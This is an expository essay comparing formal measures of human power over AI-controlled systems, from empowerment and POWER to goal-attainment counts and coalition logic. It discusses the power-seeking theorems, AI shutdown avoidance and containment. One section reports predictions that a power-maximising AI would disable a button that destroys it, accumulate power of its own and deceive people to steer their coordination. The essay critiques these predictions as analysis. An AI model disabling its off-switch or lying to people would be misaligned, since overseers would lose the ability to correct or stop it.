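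Wilson and colleagues propose calculating empowerment only over the observations an agent has preferences about. This would solve the switchboard problem, since the switches would no longer count, but it requires knowing what the person cares about, and empowerment was attractive because it didn't require that. It also wouldn't solve the problem of the scrambled machine. Reddy and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that randomly reassigning the keys on an interface does not change how much information passes from a user's commands to the next state. To discourage such interfaces, they added a term to the assistant's objective. The term relies on people giving noisier commands when the controls make no sense, which is plausible but may not hold for every user.

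High empowerment therefore does not guarantee that a person can attain any goal, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that reliably attaining many separate goals requires a certain amount of it.

### POWER: the value an agent could attain

Turner and colleagues start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each possible goal as a reward function R, which attaches a number to every state. For each R they take V*, the value of an optimal policy from a given state, and then average over many reward functions:

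POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into something like an average per step, so a reward of 0.7 at every later step gives a value of 0.7.

In the four-door example, suppose each room has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the woman stays in whichever room she enters. With the obedient machine, an optimal policy takes her to the room with the highest reward. The chance that all n rewards are below x is xⁿ, so the highest averages n/(n + 1). With four rooms, her POWER is therefore 4/5 = 0.8. With the blocked machine, she always gets room 1, whose reward averages 1/2, so her POWER is 0.5.

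A POWER of 0.5 here means that the woman has no choice at all, not that she has half of full control. Turner and colleagues calculate the same 0.5 for an agent that has been shut down permanently, because the shutdown state also has an average reward of 0.5. Only the part above 0.5 reflects what she can do. POWER is therefore useful for comparing situations under the same distribution of rewards.

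The scrambled machine scores 0.8, since an optimal policy presses whichever button leads to the best room. Turner and colleagues see a problem with assuming optimal choices, because some way of picking a lottery ticket would win the jackpot, but it seems wrong to say that a person has the power to win. They therefore define a variant in which the agent follows the best policy it knows for each reward function. If the woman trusts the labels, she presses the button labelled with the best room and gets one of the other three. The four rewards add up to 2 on average and the best averages 0.8, so the other three average (2 − 0.8)/3 = 0.4, which is her score. By this measure she is worse off than with the blocked machine, because she always misses the room she wants most. Once she learns the rule, her score rises to 0.8.

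| Machine | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | POWER if she trusts the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Blocked | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scrambled | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Guessing | 0 | 0.5 or 0.8 | 0.5 or 0.8 |
| Persuading | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Revocable | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The guessing machine gets two scores because, in an ordinary Markov decision process, what happens next cannot depend on the reward function. Her score is 0.5 if the machine's choice of room is fixed in advance, and 0.8, without using the panel, if the machine opens whichever room has the highest reward. POWER does not detect the persuading machine because it averages over everything she might want, so her score is the same whichever of those wants the machine has given her. A 10% chance that the revocable machine seals her in the corridor would lower her score to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77.

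Turner and colleagues also argue that POWER handles some situations better than empowerment. For example, suppose two restaurants each serve two starters and two main courses. One serves each starter with a particular main course, while the other lets diners combine them freely. In both restaurants a diner can reach two outcomes at each course, so the original empowerment formula gives 1 bit either way. But if she values each dish at a random amount from 0 to 1, the best fixed meal is worth about 1.23 on average and the best free combination about 1.33. POWER distinguishes the restaurants because it adds up the rewards from both courses. The closed-loop form of empowerment also distinguishes them, giving 1 bit for two possible meals and 2 bits for four.

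### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues wanted to test the claim of instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made prominent. It holds that intelligent agents, including AI systems, with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as survival and resources, because these are useful for almost any final goal. The theorems show that part of this tendency follows from the structure of the environment. They do not assume human-like drives, which critics had said the claim projects onto machines.

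Suppose an agent in a corridor can either shut down or enter a wing and choose one of its three rooms. It then stays in that end state forever. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown in three quarters of the assignments.

The general proof uses a symmetry. In any assignment where shutdown is best, swapping its reward with that of room 1 makes room 1 best. The swap never turns two different assignments into the same one, so at least as many assignments favour the wing as favour shutdown. Whenever the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, the same argument shows that the state with more options has at least as much POWER as the other for "most" reward functions. "Most" here means that, for any starting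 rewards, at least as many reassignments of them satisfy the inequality as violate it.

A similar result shows that, under some further conditions, the action that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions. These results hold for any discount factor, but few environments have the exact symmetry they need. Another theorem covers more environments, but only for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up in the parts of the environment that contain more states they can stay in, or more cycles they can repeat. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual score.

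The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to only 2/3. Going north-east is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the state with more options is a detour for most goals.

The theorems assume an optimal agent that can see the whole state of a finite environment. Turner and colleagues stress that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their work does not prove superintelligent AI would seek power. But they conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

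Later work tried to extend the results to trained agents. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli considered retargetable decision-makers, which pursue different outcomes when some parameter changes, such as the reward function used in training. They speculated that a highly capable agent might learn internal goals that depend on its training rewards, in which case most reward settings would produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that this goes far beyond what they proved. He also places a 2023 theorem about trained agents, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, among results that support the claim that agents keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but not that they pursue power as such.

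### From the theorems to a prediction about AI

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI requires the strongest claim, and that the theorems do not establish it.

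Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, and sets out to prove it with fewer assumptions than the earlier theorems. Those theorems assume that agents maximise a sum of rewards over time, and some describe the environment in great detail. Tarsney instead lets an agent move through a tree of choices and chance events, with any preferences over the final outcomes. He finds that power is useful in general, but that we often cannot say which of two options gives more of it unless we know something about the agent's goals.

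For example, one option might let an agent choose between two of the four rooms, while another tosses a coin and lets it choose among all four on heads but sends it to room 1 on tails. If each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the first option is worth 0.667 on average and the second 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. But if one room, equally likely to be any of the four, is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the first option is worth 0.5 on average and the second 0.625. Which option is better therefore depends on how the rewards are drawn, even though both methods treat all four rooms alike.

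Thorstad raises a different problem, with the counting itself. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. In the corridor example, if we split shutdown into nine such states, the best end state is a harmless one in 9 cases out of 12, so the three-quarters majority is exactly reversed.

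Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, we have an easy way to make them safe. If they would see that all its states are much alike and value them similarly, then we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either. The second option seems to me the right way to model agents, but a defender can accept it and still keep part of the argument.

An agent that wants something done in the world usually has to be running to do it, however many different states we count as being switched off. But this defence now relies on an assumption about what agents want, not on the number of states.

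**Would a particular AI pursue it?** Thorstad's main objection here is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. If its rewards make shutdown best, it will shut down, even if most rearrangements of those rewards would have made it resist. He compares this to a man who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values the man places on the two outcomes would make him a robber, but that does not mean he was close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of bad rearrangements without making him more dangerous.

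Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say their conclusion about an arbitrary reward function applies when we have no prior information, and that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify good rewards. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds two premises to the argument: intelligence does not guarantee good final goals, and it is hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed an unwanted tendency. The dispute is then about how reliably training selects goals, which the theorems do not cover.

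Thorstad is fairly optimistic on that question. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a language model can recognise the problem, but weaker evidence about how an agent built on such a model would act, since the agent may not take the action that the model describes as right. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether aligning AI agents will be hard.

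An AI could value power without valuing it above everything else, so it might not go as far as disempowering humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Keeping options open also doesn't obviously require disempowering people. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering them might even close off options, by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

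Tarsney's results lend some support to the case for instrumental convergence. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would do at least as well as it could in any other position, whatever its goals were. The difficulty of ranking options by power therefore matters less when absolute or near-absolute power is within reach, and Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of attaining such power. This does not settle what an agent would do if it also cared about how it gained that power. But it does mean we can learn little about strong systems from weak ones, which have no such opportunity.

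### Whether an AI's gain is a human loss

An AI that seeks POWER does not necessarily take it from people. Turner and colleagues define POWER for one agent at a time, so one agent's gain need not equal another's loss. They say they do not yet understand formally when or why POWER-seeking disempowers other agents.

Suppose the woman can enter any of four rooms and a robot can enter only a fifth. Each cares only about which room it occupies, with rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 as before. Her POWER is 0.8 and the robot's is 0.5. If the robot takes three of her rooms for its own use, its POWER rises to 0.8 and hers falls to 0.5. If it instead unlocks three unused rooms and keeps them for itself, its POWER also rises to 0.8, but hers stays at 0.8. If it shares those three rooms with her, she has seven to choose from and her POWER rises to 7/8 = 0.875.

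The robot gains the same amount of POWER in all three cases, so we can't infer her POWER from the robot's. The harmless case depends on her having no use for the unlocked rooms and not minding what the robot does in them. If she had been planning to open them herself, the robot's gain would have left her worse off.

She can also lose POWER when no one gains any. If three of her doors rust shut, her POWER falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the robot's stays the same.

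## How many goals a person can attain

Empowerment does not take goals into account, and POWER in its basic form assumes that an agent pursues each goal perfectly. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed a measure that counts the goals a person could attain given how she would actually pursue them, including her mistakes. They revised it in 2026.

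Counting what people can do is an older idea. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that under three plausible axioms, the only way to compare how much freedom sets of options offer is to count the options. They called this principle "naive". Heitzig and Potham's measure is also a count, but a goal the person would attain only some of the time counts for less than one.

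### Capability and power

A goal g is again a set of states, and the woman's goal-attainment capability C(s, g) in state s is

- 1 if s is already in g,
- 0 if s is not in g and nothing more can happen,
- γ · E[C(s′, g)] in every other case.

E[…] is the average over the possible next states s′, weighted by how likely each is if she acts as she would when pursuing g, other people behave as expected and the AI follows its own policy. The discount factor γ is below 1, so her capability is the probability that she reaches the goal, reduced for every step it takes. If she succeeds 90% of the time, always in two steps, then with γ = 0.99 her capability is 0.9 × 0.99² ≈ 0.88.

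To calculate this, the AI needs a model of how she would behave for each goal she might have, and the model can include habits, slips and false beliefs. The AI doesn't need to know which goal she actually has. Heitzig and Potham leave that out on purpose, because people's goals change and are hard to infer from their behavior.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all her possible goals:

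W(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goals and the exponent ζ is above 1, usually 2. The sum is an effective number of goals. If she can choose among k goals and attain any of them for certain and without delay, W = log₂ k. If each of four doors opens on request only 90% of the time, the effective number is 4 × 0.9² = 3.24, and her individual power is 1.70 bits.

### The axioms behind the formula

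Six axioms concern a person's capability to reach a goal. Capability must depend only on how probable each course of events is. It must be 0 exactly when she has no chance of reaching the goal, 1 when she has already reached it, and below 1 otherwise. Its value now must depend only on the values it may have one step later, and must rise smoothly with them. If two situations share a possible next step, that step must not affect which situation gives her the higher capability.

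These axioms do not fully determine the recursion, because they permit two further transformations of the probabilities. Heitzig and Potham chose the plainest version, saying that "it seems more honest to make a pragmatic choice" than to invent axioms for it. Under this version, long projects can count for very little. With γ = 0.99 per day, a goal that a person is certain to attain in a year has a capability of 0.026, and after squaring it counts for less than a thousandth of a goal. A designer can give such goals more weight by setting γ closer to 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow γ = 1 in their study of the measure because they look only at a fixed number of steps.

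Seven more axioms lead from capability to individual power. The first four together force the formula to be some function of a sum, with one term per goal:

- Neutrality: it matters how many goals have each level of capability, but not which goals they are.
- Monotonicity: power rises, without jumps, when any capability rises.
- Independence: a goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which of them gives more power.
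- Unreachable goals: adding a goal that she has no chance of attaining changes nothing.

The fifth axiom, reliability preference, requires power to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. This pushes the exponent above 1. Suppose a person can press button 1, which opens room 1 or 2 at random, or button 3, which opens room 3 or 4 at random. Her capability for each room is 0.5. With an exponent of 1, the effective number of goals is 4 × 0.5 = 2, the same as if she could choose between two rooms for certain. With an exponent of 2, it is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Heitzig and Potham think a person has more power when she can choose between two rooms for certain than when she has these two random buttons, and most people would probably agree.

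However, the axiom can assign less power to someone whose choice affects the outcome than to someone whose choice has no effect. Suppose a machine opens the requested room 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. With an exponent of 2, the effective number of goals is 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, or −0.64 bits. Someone whose machine opens room 1 whatever she presses has more power, at 0 bits. An exponent close enough to 1 would reverse this ranking, but any exponent above 1 gives the same odd result for buttons that work only slightly more often than chance. This seems to me the easiest of the power axioms to reject.

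The sixth axiom requires that delaying every goal equally does not change which situation gives more power. To satisfy this, each term must be either capability raised to a positive or negative exponent, or the logarithm of capability. Negative exponents and logarithms are undefined when capability is 0, so the exponent must be positive.

The seventh axiom is additivity. If a lamp with two settings is independent of the doors, and each goal combines a room with a lamp setting, then four rooms and two settings make eight goals. Her 3 bits are the sum of 2 bits for the rooms and 1 for the lamp. This axiom produces the logarithm. It is easy to give up because the logarithm does not change which situation gives a particular person more power. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham called their choice of this function "somewhat arbitrary".

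The axioms require only that the exponent exceed 1. Heitzig and Potham choose 2 for symmetry. If a machine opened one of the four rooms at random whatever she pressed, her score would be log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits, the negative of the 2 bits she scores with the obedient machine. They interpret this as a case in which nature has all the power. This argument would not persuade somebody who thinks a random door and a permanently blocked one leave her equally powerless.

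### The six machines

For the door cases, let the four rooms be the only goals, the exponent 2, and the discount so close to 1 that it makes no difference. With the obedient machine, her capability is 1 for every room, so her individual power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With the blocked machine, she can attain only one goal, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

With the scrambled machine, she trusts the labels and never gets the room she wants. Every capability is 0, so her score is the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity. Pressing buttons at random would be better, since she would get the room she wants a quarter of the time and score −2 bits. Once she learns the rule, her score is 2 bits. Unlike reachability and ordinary empowerment, this measure depends on what she knows.

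The infinite score comes from leaving the corridor off the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to some goal, which keeps individual power from falling below 0, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this requirement. If staying in the corridor also counts as a goal, she has already attained it, and the scores become log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits for the obedient machine, 1 for the blocked one and 0 for the scrambled one.

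The persuading machine scores 2 bits. Like POWER, the measure covers every goal she might have, so a change in the goal she holds does not affect the score.

The revocable machine also scores 2 bits as long as it never seals the doors. In the 2025 version, however, the AI assumes that the person expects the worst action it has not bindingly ruled out. All four buttons would then look equally useless to her, because the machine could seal the doors whichever she pressed. If habit does not guide her, the AI predicts that she will press at random, and the score falls to −2 bits. A binding promise not to seal the doors would bring it back to 2. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption because it gives the AI a reason to make promises, and they do not defend it as realistic.

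The theory does not cover the guessing machine. The formula lets the AI's action depend on the state of the world but not on the person's actual goal, and the guessing machine acts on her goal directly. If it guessed by watching which door she glanced at, her glance would be an action that changes the state, and the machine would be an obedient one with her glance as the button. If nothing she does reveals her goal, the model cannot represent what the machine does. Setting every capability to 1 would give 2 bits, but that would assume an answer to the disputed question of whether a person must act to be in control.

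### What her behaviour reveals about her goal

Individual power and empowerment are both expressed in bits, but they measure different things. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect them through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is the mutual information between a person's goal and the whole course of events. It measures how much an observer would learn about what she wanted by watching what happened. With the obedient machine, an observer who sees room 3 open knows that she wanted room 3. If all four goals were equally likely beforehand, goal revelation is 2 bits. With the blocked machine, it is 0.

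Their main result is a chain of inequalities:

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

B is a floor that rises with individual power, and the directed information is the information that her actions, as she actually behaves, carry into later states. Empowerment here is the closed-loop version, which lets her respond to events. The floor requires N equally likely goals, no two of which can both count as attained, and none of which she has attained at the start. Its formula is

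B = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^W / N,

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If e is above (N − 1)/N, the error rate of a blind guess, B is 0. For the four doors that open on request 90% of the time, W is 1.70 bits, e is 0.19 and B is about 1 bit.

The proof of the floor uses an observer who guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came true. This guess is right at least as often as she succeeds. Averaged over the goals, she succeeds at least 2^W / N of the time, because discounting and the exponent can only make the terms in W smaller. The guess is therefore wrong with probability at most e. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain after such a guess. Uncertainty about whether the guess was right accounts for at most h(e) bits. If the guess was wrong, uncertainty about which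 of the other N − 1 goals she had adds at most e · log₂(N − 1) bits on average. Subtracting both from the initial log₂ N bits gives B.

The ceiling holds because her goal affects the world only through her actions. In a simple chain from goal to actions to outcomes, the outcomes can't carry more information about the goal than about the actions. But this argument fails when she also uses past outcomes to choose her next action. James Massey solved this problem in 1990 for communication channels with feedback by counting, at each step, only the information that flows from the actions so far into the next state. The total is called the directed information. It equals goal revelation plus any information from variation in her actions that her goal doesn't explain, such as random exploration, so it can't be smaller than goal revelation. Empowerment is the maximum directed information over all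 the ways she could behave, including the way she does, so it can't be smaller than the directed information from her actual behavior.

High individual power therefore guarantees some goal revelation and some empowerment, but neither guarantees high individual power. In the switchboard example, empowerment was high (9 bits) even though goal revelation was 0. To show that goal revelation can be high when nobody attains anything, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an interface with two goals. In 90% of cases it delivers the goal the person pursues, and in the rest it fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An observer therefore learns the person's goal completely in 90% of cases and learns nothing about it in the rest, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

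If the wires are swapped, pursuing either goal delivers the other. An observer who knows about the swap still learns her goal 90% of the time, and goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But she never attains her goal, and the floor drops from 0.531 bits to 0. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would have no reason to choose the original interface over the swapped one.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower bound on goal revelation that a company could estimate from records of how people use a system. The estimate uses the share of sessions in which users attained the goal they were pursuing and the average number of listed goals that came true per session. With four goals, a success rate of 80% and one goal coming true per session, the bound is 0.96 bits. If users never attained their own goal but always got one of the other three, the bound would still be 0.42 bits. Comparing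 the success rate with the rate expected by chance is therefore the useful way to judge whether people are in control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the estimate only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its score would make the score unreliable.

### How often the measures agree

Designed examples can exaggerate how much two measures usually differ, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve her goal. The researchers used an exponent of 1 and no discounting.

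| Quantity | Average over 50,000 states (bits) |
|---|---|
| Individual power | 1.228 |
| Empowerment | 0.585 |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 |
| Floor B | 0.274 |

The inequalities held in every state, as they must. Individual power can exceed empowerment because the inequalities limit only the floor calculated from individual power. Within an environment, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation 57.8% of the time, and the state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest floor 41.8% of the time. In this simulation, the state with the highest floor always has the highest individual power.

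With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated measures would pick the same one only 2% of the time, so this agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests. On average, the state with the highest floor also had more goal revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment. However, the simulation contained no useless switches or scrambled buttons, and the measures agreed less on the ranking of states as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

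### Which goals, and how finely divided

Individual power gives the rooms a higher score than the switches only because the list of goals includes the rooms but not the switches. If every final arrangement of the hall and the switches were a separate goal, the switches would again score higher, at 6 bits to 2.3. Heitzig and Potham see a risk that someone will specify the list badly or manipulate it. They suggest avoiding this by making every state in the AI's world model a possible goal, but that would bring back the switchboard problem.

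Some philosophers would expect this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a view, held by Ronald Dworkin and the later John Rawls, that talk of more or less freedom is shorthand for how adequate some list of specific liberties is, and that people choose the list for the sake of other values. On this view, individual power would measure something only after somebody had decided what matters, and that decision would be more important than the measurement.

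The score also depends on how finely the list divides goals. Suppose room 1 has nine chairs, and the list counts sitting in each chair as a separate goal but counts rooms 2, 3 and 4 as one goal each. A machine that opens only room 1 then gives her log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, while a machine that opens any of the other three rooms on request gives her log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Thorstad's objection to counting shutdown states works in the same way.

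Perhaps similar goals should count for less. Pattanaik and Xu argued for this with an example that van Hees (2004) retells in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*. One person can travel only by train and another only in a blue car, so neither has a choice. If both also get a red car, counting their options gives them equal freedom, though the person with a train and a car seems to have more than the person with two cars.

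A natural repair is to say that a new option adds more freedom the more it differs from the options a person already has, but van Hees shows that this leads to contradictions. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three or four weeks, and a new option's difference from a set is its distance from the nearest member. Someone who can take only one week and someone who can take only four are equally unfree. If both gain the option of three weeks, {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}, because three is further from one than from four. If both then gain the option of two weeks, {1, 2, 3} still offers more than {2, 3, 4}, because two is one week from the nearest option in either set. But if they gain the two-week option first, the same reasoning implies that {2, 3, 4} offers more than {1, 2, 3}.

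Van Hees finds similar contradictions for other ways of measuring the distance, but mentions that more recent theories of diversity avoid them by starting from different assumptions. Another option is to weight goals by how likely people are to have them, which Heitzig and Potham suggest as a possible extension. An AI could then ignore the chairs, but only if it knew something about what people want, and it would give very little weight to a person's unusual ambitions.

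The AI's model of the person matters as much as the list. If an AI wrongly believes that she has worked out the scrambled buttons, it will credit her with 2 bits while she gets nothing she wants. Heitzig and Potham warn of "convenient" but inaccurate models, since an AI that has to show high human power could do so by overestimating what people can do instead of helping them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that their guarantees apply to the modelled person, and to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

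### What an AI that maximised human power would do

Heitzig and Potham propose an AI that uses this measure, combined across people and over time, to choose its actions. It would not always take the highest-scoring action. This restraint is meant to limit the damage if the formula leaves out something important. They analyse four behaviours mathematically, each in a small model with one person.

**The AI would limit the number of options.** In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person is more likely to pick the option she wants than any other single option, but adding options makes a mistake more likely. A parameter β describes how strongly she favours the right option, and the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With the exponent ζ set to 2, this is 19 options for β = 3 and 6 for β = 2, so an AI that slightly underestimated β could remove two thirds of her options. Heitzig and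 Potham present the limit as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but with β = 3 and 19 options, she would pick the one she wanted only about 53% of the time.

**The AI would sometimes ask for confirmation.** If she gives the wrong order 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, an AI that obeys at once gives her a capability of about 0.89 for each of two goals. Asking her to confirm the order once before acting raises it to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because of the extra delay and the chance that she mistakenly rejects a correct order.

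**The AI would make binding commitments.** If a person is perfectly rational but unsure what the AI will do, the AI never lowers its score by committing to what it would have done anyway, and she can then plan around it. The AI would therefore have a reason to label its buttons correctly. An AI that maximised empowerment would lack this reason, because empowerment doesn't depend on what she believes about the buttons.

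**The AI would usually accept a pause button but disable a button that destroys it.** Each working button gives the person an extra choice, but pressing it takes away the AI's help, temporarily for the pause button and permanently for the destroy button. In one numerical example, the AI's help raises her power from 90 to 100 bits. The AI then disables the destroy button unless she is very unlikely to press it. It keeps the pause button working only if the chance that she presses it at any given step is below about 1 in 11. The general claim rests partly on approximations and numerical examples like this one.

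Heitzig and Potham offer other predictions as hypotheses, without a formal analysis. They expect the AI to follow social norms, split resources fairly evenly, and withhold dangerous tools from people who would probably hurt themselves or others. They also expect some less welcome behaviour. The AI might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. It might also deceive people about one another when true beliefs would make them coordinate badly. For example, if savers would panic and start a bank run on learning how nervous the others were, the AI could protect everyone's savings by lying about it.

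The experimental evidence is slight. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham trained an AI in a small grid world where a locked door kept a simulated person out of part of the grid. The AI did not know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The result about the destroy button is the most troubling of these predictions, because whether people can permanently stop the AI depends on the AI's own estimate of how much it helps them. An AI that overestimated its usefulness would disable the button, believing that this benefited them. Heitzig and Potham reply that it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since the AI disables the button only when doing so increases human power as they measure it. But this assumes that the AI has measured that power correctly, and people most need the button when it hasn't. They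 also suggest making the AI assume that, at each step, there is a small chance it will break down or start minimising human power. This is meant to stop it from making people too dependent on it, but they do not calculate whether it would also lead the AI to leave the button working.

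## What people can guarantee whatever the AI does

Reachability, empowerment, POWER and individual power can all give the revocable machine the same score as the obedient one if it never seals the doors. This is because each can take the machine's behaviour as given and measure what the woman can do in response. With the revocable machine, she can do everything she could do with the obedient one, but only as long as the machine lets her.

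### Control by permission

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of doors that are all open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. The person still goes wherever she likes, but only because the doorkeeper is willing, so Pettit says the doorkeeper has "standby control" over her choice. On his account, which he calls freedom as non-domination, she is free only if nobody can interfere at their own discretion. A worker whose employer can dismiss her at will lacks this freedom, even if the employer is kind and never dismisses anyone.

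Pettit holds that only another agent can dominate someone, so when a door rusts shut and removes an option, he treats this as a loss of capacity rather than domination. Whether an AI has a will in the relevant sense is debatable. The formal theories apply either way, since they require only a list of things the AI might do.

Domination also comes in degrees. Pettit says it varies with how lasting the power to interfere is, whether that power can remove an option or only penalise or misrepresent it, and how difficult or dangerous it would be to interfere. By this standard, a machine that can seal the doors with one signal dominates the woman more than one that would first have to get past three guards. The simplest formal approach leaves out these differences and is based only on what she could secure in the worst case.

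### What an agent can force

Game theorists developed tools for this in the 1980s to study voting in committees. An effectivity function lists, for each person or group, the sets of outcomes they can force. Under the usual definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017), a person can force a set X if she has a strategy that guarantees an outcome in X whatever the other players do.

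With the obedient machine, the woman can guarantee getting into whichever of the four rooms she chooses. The revocable machine adds a fifth outcome, in which every door is sealed and she stays in the corridor. If she presses button 3, she ends up in either room 3 or the corridor. She can still veto the other three rooms, but she can no longer guarantee getting into the one she wants.

Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, turned effectivity into a formal language called coalition logic. The formula [C]φ means that the group C, which may be a single person, can guarantee that φ is true after the next move. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, describe a language that also covers what happens later. In their notation, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ means that A has a strategy that eventually makes φ true whatever everyone else does, and □ means "at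 every moment from now on". Secure control over the doors can then be written as

□(⟨⟨woman⟩⟩◇room 1 ∧ ⟨⟨woman⟩⟩◇room 2 ∧ ⟨⟨woman⟩⟩◇room 3 ∧ ⟨⟨woman⟩⟩◇room 4),

where the □ covers every course that events could take. In words, no matter what has happened so far, she still has a way into each room that the machine can't block. Alur and colleagues use a formula of the same shape to require that a computer processor never be locked out of a memory cell. They contrast it with a weaker formula, under which the processor can reach the cell if all the other processors cooperate. They call the weaker property "collaborative possibility" and the stronger one "adversarial possibility". The revocable machine gives the woman only the weaker one.

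A computer can check such a formula in time proportional to the size of the model, but the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of components. A system with 300 on-off parts can have about 10⁹⁰ states. Alur and colleagues report that no general method can settle every case if the players see only part of the state, as people usually do.

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, expresses the same idea with a table. Each row is a way the agent could choose to be, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the world that results. A set of worlds S is ensurable if some row lies entirely inside S, preventable if some row lies entirely outside it, and controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable. This matches Chin and colleagues' view that nobody controls a foregone conclusion. For example, the sun will rise tomorrow whichever row the agent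 chooses, so the sunrise is ensurable but not preventable, and therefore not controllable.

### Having a reply to every action

Suppose there are only two doors and two buttons. The woman chooses a button while the machine chooses whether to wire the buttons straight or crossed, and neither sees the other's choice.

| | Straight wiring | Crossed wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Press button 1 | Room 1 | Room 2 |
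| Press button 2 | Room 2 | Room 1 |

Suppose someone wants to open room 1 by pressing a button. For every wiring, there is a button that opens it, but there is no button that opens it under every wiring. The two statements differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". A guarantee requires the second kind of claim, that there is one choice that works whatever the AI does. An optimist who says that people will find an answer to anything an AI does is making only the first kind.

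What she can force depends on which of them can respond to the other's choice. If she sees the wiring before she presses, she can follow the rule "press whichever button now leads to room 1", which adds a row to the table that leads to room 1 in both columns. If the machine detects her press before it sets the wiring, it can force her into room 2 every time. A machine that can predict her choice has the same advantage without waiting, so better prediction by AI systems could reduce what people can guarantee even if those systems gain no new physical abilities.

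When neither the person nor the machine can see or predict the other's choice, neither can force which room she ends up in. This is the game of Matching Pennies. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) uses it to show that when one agent can't force an outcome, it doesn't follow that anyone else can prevent it. Wang calls an agent fully unable with respect to a proposition if it can force neither the proposition nor its opposite, and suggests this as a standard for AI containment. The machine here meets the standard, since it can neither get her into room 1 nor keep her out. But she can't choose her room either, so showing that an AI can't force a bad outcome is not enough to show that people can force a good one.

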